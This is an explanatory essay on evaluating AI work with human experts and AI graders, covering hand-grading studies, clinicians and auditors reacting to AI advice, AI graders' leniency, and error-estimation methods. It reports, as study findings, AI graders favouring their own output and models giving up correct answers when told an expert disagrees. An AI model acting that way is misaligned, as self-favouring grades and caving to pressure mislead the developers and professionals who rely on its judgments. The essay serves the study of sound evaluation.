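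Epoch AI graded newer models by hand in November 2026. None of the six models met the standard for employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

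These results are good evidence that specialists can still find faults in the work of leading models when they know the task and take the time. The 17-point gap also shows that hand-grading can reveal differences that don't show up in benchmark scores. Some of the criteria probably reflect Epoch's own preferences, such as its style of chart, and graders have a reason to be strict with a model that might replace them. But graders elsewhere would also count the faulty experiment as a fault.

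### Persuasive explanations and unfamiliar specialties

Polished writing can make wrong advice more convincing. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the clinicians saw visual explanations. In another study they cite, a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained errors.

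Clinicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a 2024 trial that Bokov and colleagues describe, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. The participants in these studies were treating or diagnosing patients, so the results are only indirect evidence of how they would rate a model's work. Still, a physician who can't tell when to follow a model's advice will probably have trouble scoring it.

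Bokov and colleagues' scoring rules limit how much good writing can compensate for a false statement. Their physicians scored AI second opinions from 0 to 3 on eight criteria. If a response invented a clinically important fact, such as a test result, it scored 0 for factual accuracy. If its diagnosis or treatment plan relied on that fact, it could score at most 1 on those criteria. These rules work only if the physician notices the invented fact, which is easier for a test result that isn't in the patient's file than for a doubtful claim about a rare drug.

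Some errors may fall outside a rater's specialty. The AI second opinions combined the views of several medical specialties, and physicians assessed each case from the standpoint of three. When eight models chose specialties for a further set of cases, they picked five 83% of the time, partly because they tended to use the maximum allowed. But a neurologist who reads a five-specialty report may have to take the infectious-disease section on trust, and an overall score won't show which parts the neurologist could check.

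### Estimating how many errors experts miss

Planted errors, which a developer can use to test rubrics and raters, can also show whether AI assistance helps experts. Suppose an expert working alone catches 60 of 100 planted errors, and an AI checker flags 70. If the two miss errors independently, the expert should catch about 18 of the 30 that the checker missed, bringing their total to 88. But if the expert reviews only what the checker flagged and wrongly dismisses seven of those 70 errors, the total will be 63. The developer should therefore test the expert alone, the checker alone and the two together, and include some correct passages to count false alarms.

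Planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's natural ones, because someone had to think of them. For natural errors, a developer can use a method that ecologists developed for counting animals. Two experts search the same AI report separately, and the developer compares their lists:

estimated total = errors the first found × errors the second found / errors both found

If the first expert finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they have found 14, so about one remains. The estimate is better read as a minimum, because it will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find. An omission that neither expert thinks to look for, like Anna's deadline, won't affect the calculation.

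### Auditors who discount advice from AI

Raters may also react to knowing that a machine did the work. In *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, Benjamin Commerford and colleagues had 170 auditors from the four largest firms review a bank's allowance for bad loans. Evidence from the auditor's own firm suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. All the auditors saw the same evidence, but some were told it came from the firm's human specialists and others that it came from the firm's AI system. Each auditor then proposed a correction to the accounts.

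Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, ran a similar experiment with 98 audit managers and an insurance company, again with a possible misstatement of $28 million. They varied how fully the specialist explained the evidence. The table gives the average correction in millions of dollars:

| Condition | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from AI |
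|---|---|---|
| Bank's estimate used detailed market data | 19.8 | 11.2 |
| Bank's estimate used its staff's judgment | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| Insurer, brief explanation from specialist | 19.2 | 12.8 |
| Insurer, detailed explanation from specialist | 15.7 | 16.7 |

The bank auditors discounted the AI system only when the bank's own method looked systematic. That method was still open to bias, as the bank had used only the two most favourable of the three property-price indices used by the auditor's firm. A larger correction was therefore probably better, and prejudice against AI made it easier for the bank to defend a doubtful figure. When the insurance managers were given a fuller explanation, they relied on human and AI evidence equally, partly because they relied less on the human specialists once they saw the details.

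Both results are tentative. Commerford and colleagues excluded 29 auditors who misremembered details of the case, and the pattern was no longer statistically significant when they included those auditors. In the insurance experiment, the gap after a brief explanation was significant, but the changes after a fuller explanation were not. Only 4% of the bank auditors had worked with AI on an audit, and today's auditors may react differently.

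A later study traces some of the discount to auditors' doubts about their own skills. Moone (2026), in *Study*, describes two experiments by researchers at the University of Illinois and Erasmus University Rotterdam. Before working on a case, some experienced auditors in the Netherlands wrote about their strongest professional skill and others wrote about their weakest. Those who wrote about a strength were less likely to discount good advice that a specialist had based on AI. The researchers suspect that the pressure to learn about AI makes many auditors feel inadequate, and that they protect themselves by dismissing its output.

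If a few minutes of writing can change how much an auditor relies on advice, that reliance depends partly on something other than the advice. The advice in these experiments was good, so relying on it more was an improvement. But a developer also needs raters to reject bad advice, and a more confident auditor might accept that more readily too. A simpler approach would be to include some human work and hide whether a person or a model wrote each answer, as GDPval did. Any remaining difference between the scores of human and model answers would then have to come from the work itself or from clues in its style about who wrote it.

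### AI graders compared with professionals

AI graders are always available, so developers are tempted to use them instead of experts. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI graders with 26 professionals from a large payment network. Payment networks sort merchants into more than 800 categories, such as grocery stores and pawn shops, which carry different risks of fraud and disputed payments. Each of the five models described five levels of risk and named three categories as examples of each level. The models and the professionals then scored the descriptions out of 10.

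The AI graders' scores were on average 0.46 points higher than the professionals'. The professionals' scores for a given model had a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 0.9, so two professionals would typically differ by 0.8 to 1.0 points if their scores roughly follow a bell curve. The average AI grader was therefore closer to the panel's average than two professionals usually were to each other. But averaging the AI graders' scores won't remove a leniency they all share.

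AI graders can also be biased towards their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own descriptions 1.14 points higher than the professionals did, which is about the same as the gap between the professionals' average scores for the best and worst of the five models (1.15 points). GPT-5.1 scored its own work within 0.01 points of the professionals' average, but 0.33 points lower than the other AI graders did. A developer who picked the grader closest to other AI graders would have missed GPT-5.1's agreement with the professionals.

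In medicine, the gap between AI graders and experts looks larger. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026), six medical experts judged whether AI answers to open-ended exam questions were correct. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.921 among the experts and 0.649 between the experts and an AI grader. The experts' figure comes from only 15 control questions, and the researchers had already removed one expert whose verdicts stood out, which would raise it. The AI grader's figure comes from 743 answers. The true difference is probably smaller.

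More importantly, the AI grader accepted 270 answers, while the experts accepted 220. Together with the kappa, these totals imply that the grader passed about 83 answers that experts had rejected, nearly a third of all those it passed, and rejected about 33 that experts had accepted. A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements and found that the grader relied heavily on overlap with the official answer and often missed errors elsewhere in a response, including medical terms that don't exist. Some of the errors were in the models' Polish, so AI graders might do better in English.

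An AI grader can be useful on one criterion and nearly useless on another. Bokov and colleagues adjusted their grader's instructions to bring its scores as close as possible to those of six physicians. On new cases, its average error on the scale from 0 to 3 was 0.50 for treatment plans, 1.07 for safety and 1.67 for the final conclusion. Always giving the physicians' median score, regardless of the response, would produce an average error of at most 1.5. The 1.67 may include penalties for missing scores and could come from as few as six ratings, but it doesn't support using the grader for the final conclusion. Bokov and colleagues also cite a 2026 comparison in which the best of five AI graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria, and combining the graders helped little.

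### Why matching the average is easier than matching an expert

In Chi and colleagues' study of emotional support, AI graders matched the average of two trained raters on endorsement more closely than the raters matched each other. This was partly because an average is easier to match than one rater's ratings, and a developer can estimate how much easier.

Suppose two experts' scores correlate at 0.50. Each expert's scores then correlate at √0.50, or 0.71, with the view that the experts share. An AI grader that is worse than the experts might correlate with it at only 0.60. If all their personal errors are independent, the formula is

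correlation with the panel's average = correlation with the shared view × √(reliability of the average)

| Experts in the panel | Another expert's correlation with the average | AI grader's correlation with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The fair comparison for the grader's 0.52 with a panel of three is the 0.61 that another expert would reach with the same panel. Comparing it with the 0.50 between single experts would wrongly suggest that the grader is better than an expert. A developer with no spare expert can leave out one panel member at a time and compare both that person and the grader with the average of the rest.

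Chi and colleagues' trained raters agreed with each other at 0.40 on endorsement. If that figure behaves like a correlation, a third trained rater should agree with their average at about 0.48. The AI graders agreed with that average at 0.63 to 0.65, so averaging explains about a third of their apparent lead. The rest may be real, because an AI grader can apply a standard more consistently than a person, or it may come from the large uncertainty about the 0.40.

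### Models that give up correct answers

Disagreement attributed to an expert can also make a model's answers worse. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) had five models answer 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and contracts, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. They then told the model, without giving a reason, either that another assistant disagreed or that another assistant specialising in the subject disagreed. Every model's accuracy fell after the specialist's disagreement, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points.

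The models were more willing to change wrong answers than right ones, but high accuracy makes that insufficient. If a model has 90 of 100 answers right and changes a tenth of them, it loses nine. To break even, it has to correct nine of its ten mistakes. In general, changes raise accuracy only if

share of wrong answers changed / share of right answers changed > accuracy / (1 − accuracy)

In another test, where the disagreement came with an argument, GPT-4o-mini started at 91.8% accuracy. It changed 70.0% of its wrong answers, which raised accuracy by 5.7 points, and 27.7% of its right answers, which lowered it by 25.4 points.

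The expert label accounted for only some of the loss in accuracy. Compared with anonymous disagreement, expert-labelled disagreement lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 5.2 points but raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 2.4. These are old models, and results for newer ones, tested on a smaller set of questions, varied widely. GPT-5.6-terra lost 8.8 points after expert-labelled disagreement, while Claude Opus 4.8 rarely changed its answers and lost no accuracy.

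The losses would be smaller with a real expert. The "expert" in the experiment was another AI assistant that always contradicted the model, so it was wrong whenever the model was right. A human expert as accurate as the model would be right in about half of their disagreements, if the two make mistakes independently. Models may also respond differently to a person.

The experiment still points to a risk for professionals who check AI work in conversation. If a tax adviser wrongly objects to an answer and the model then agrees, the adviser may take this as confirmation. It would be safer to keep the model's first answer and ask the model to point to the evidence for any change. Tang and Lin tested an instruction to change an answer only if the excerpt supported the change. Across three models, the instruction reduced harmful changes from 171 to 76 when the disagreement came without reasons.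 It helped less when the disagreement included an argument, as a professional's objection usually would.

### Parts of the work that can be checked independently

Experts' scores matter less where a developer can check the work itself. Lu and colleagues did this for company valuations by leaving mechanical criteria to computer code. Anna's tax advice can be divided in a similar way:

| Part of the advice | How to check it |
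|---|---|
| When Anna moved out | Documents in her file |
| The two-out-of-five-years rule | The tax code |
| Whether each sale date qualifies | Counting the months |
| When she stops qualifying | Counting the months, once someone thinks to ask |
| Whether the tax authority accepts her claim | The later outcome |
| Which risks to warn her about | Professional judgment |

Researchers can usually check only part of a model's answer against later outcomes. The patients in Bokov and colleagues' cases had established diagnoses, which could show whether a model had identified the disease but not whether its treatment plan was the best available. Wang and colleagues used four years of payment records to check which categories of merchant were risky, but the records couldn't show whether a model's explanation would be useful to an analyst.

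Even a partial check like this can correct an impression that good writing creates. The payment professionals gave GPT-5.1's descriptions a score of 8.81, almost as high as the 8.88 they gave the winner, Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the risk levels GPT-5.1 gave its example categories correlated with the payment records at only 0.56, fourth among the five models, compared with 0.77 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With 15 categories per model, that gap could be due to chance, but the professionals' scores alone would have given a developer no reason to look for it.

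None of these checks will find an omission unless someone knows what is missing. A developer can have another professional do the same task without seeing the AI's answer, then compare the issues the professional raised with those the AI raised. This takes as long as doing the work by hand, so it is practical only for a sample of tasks.
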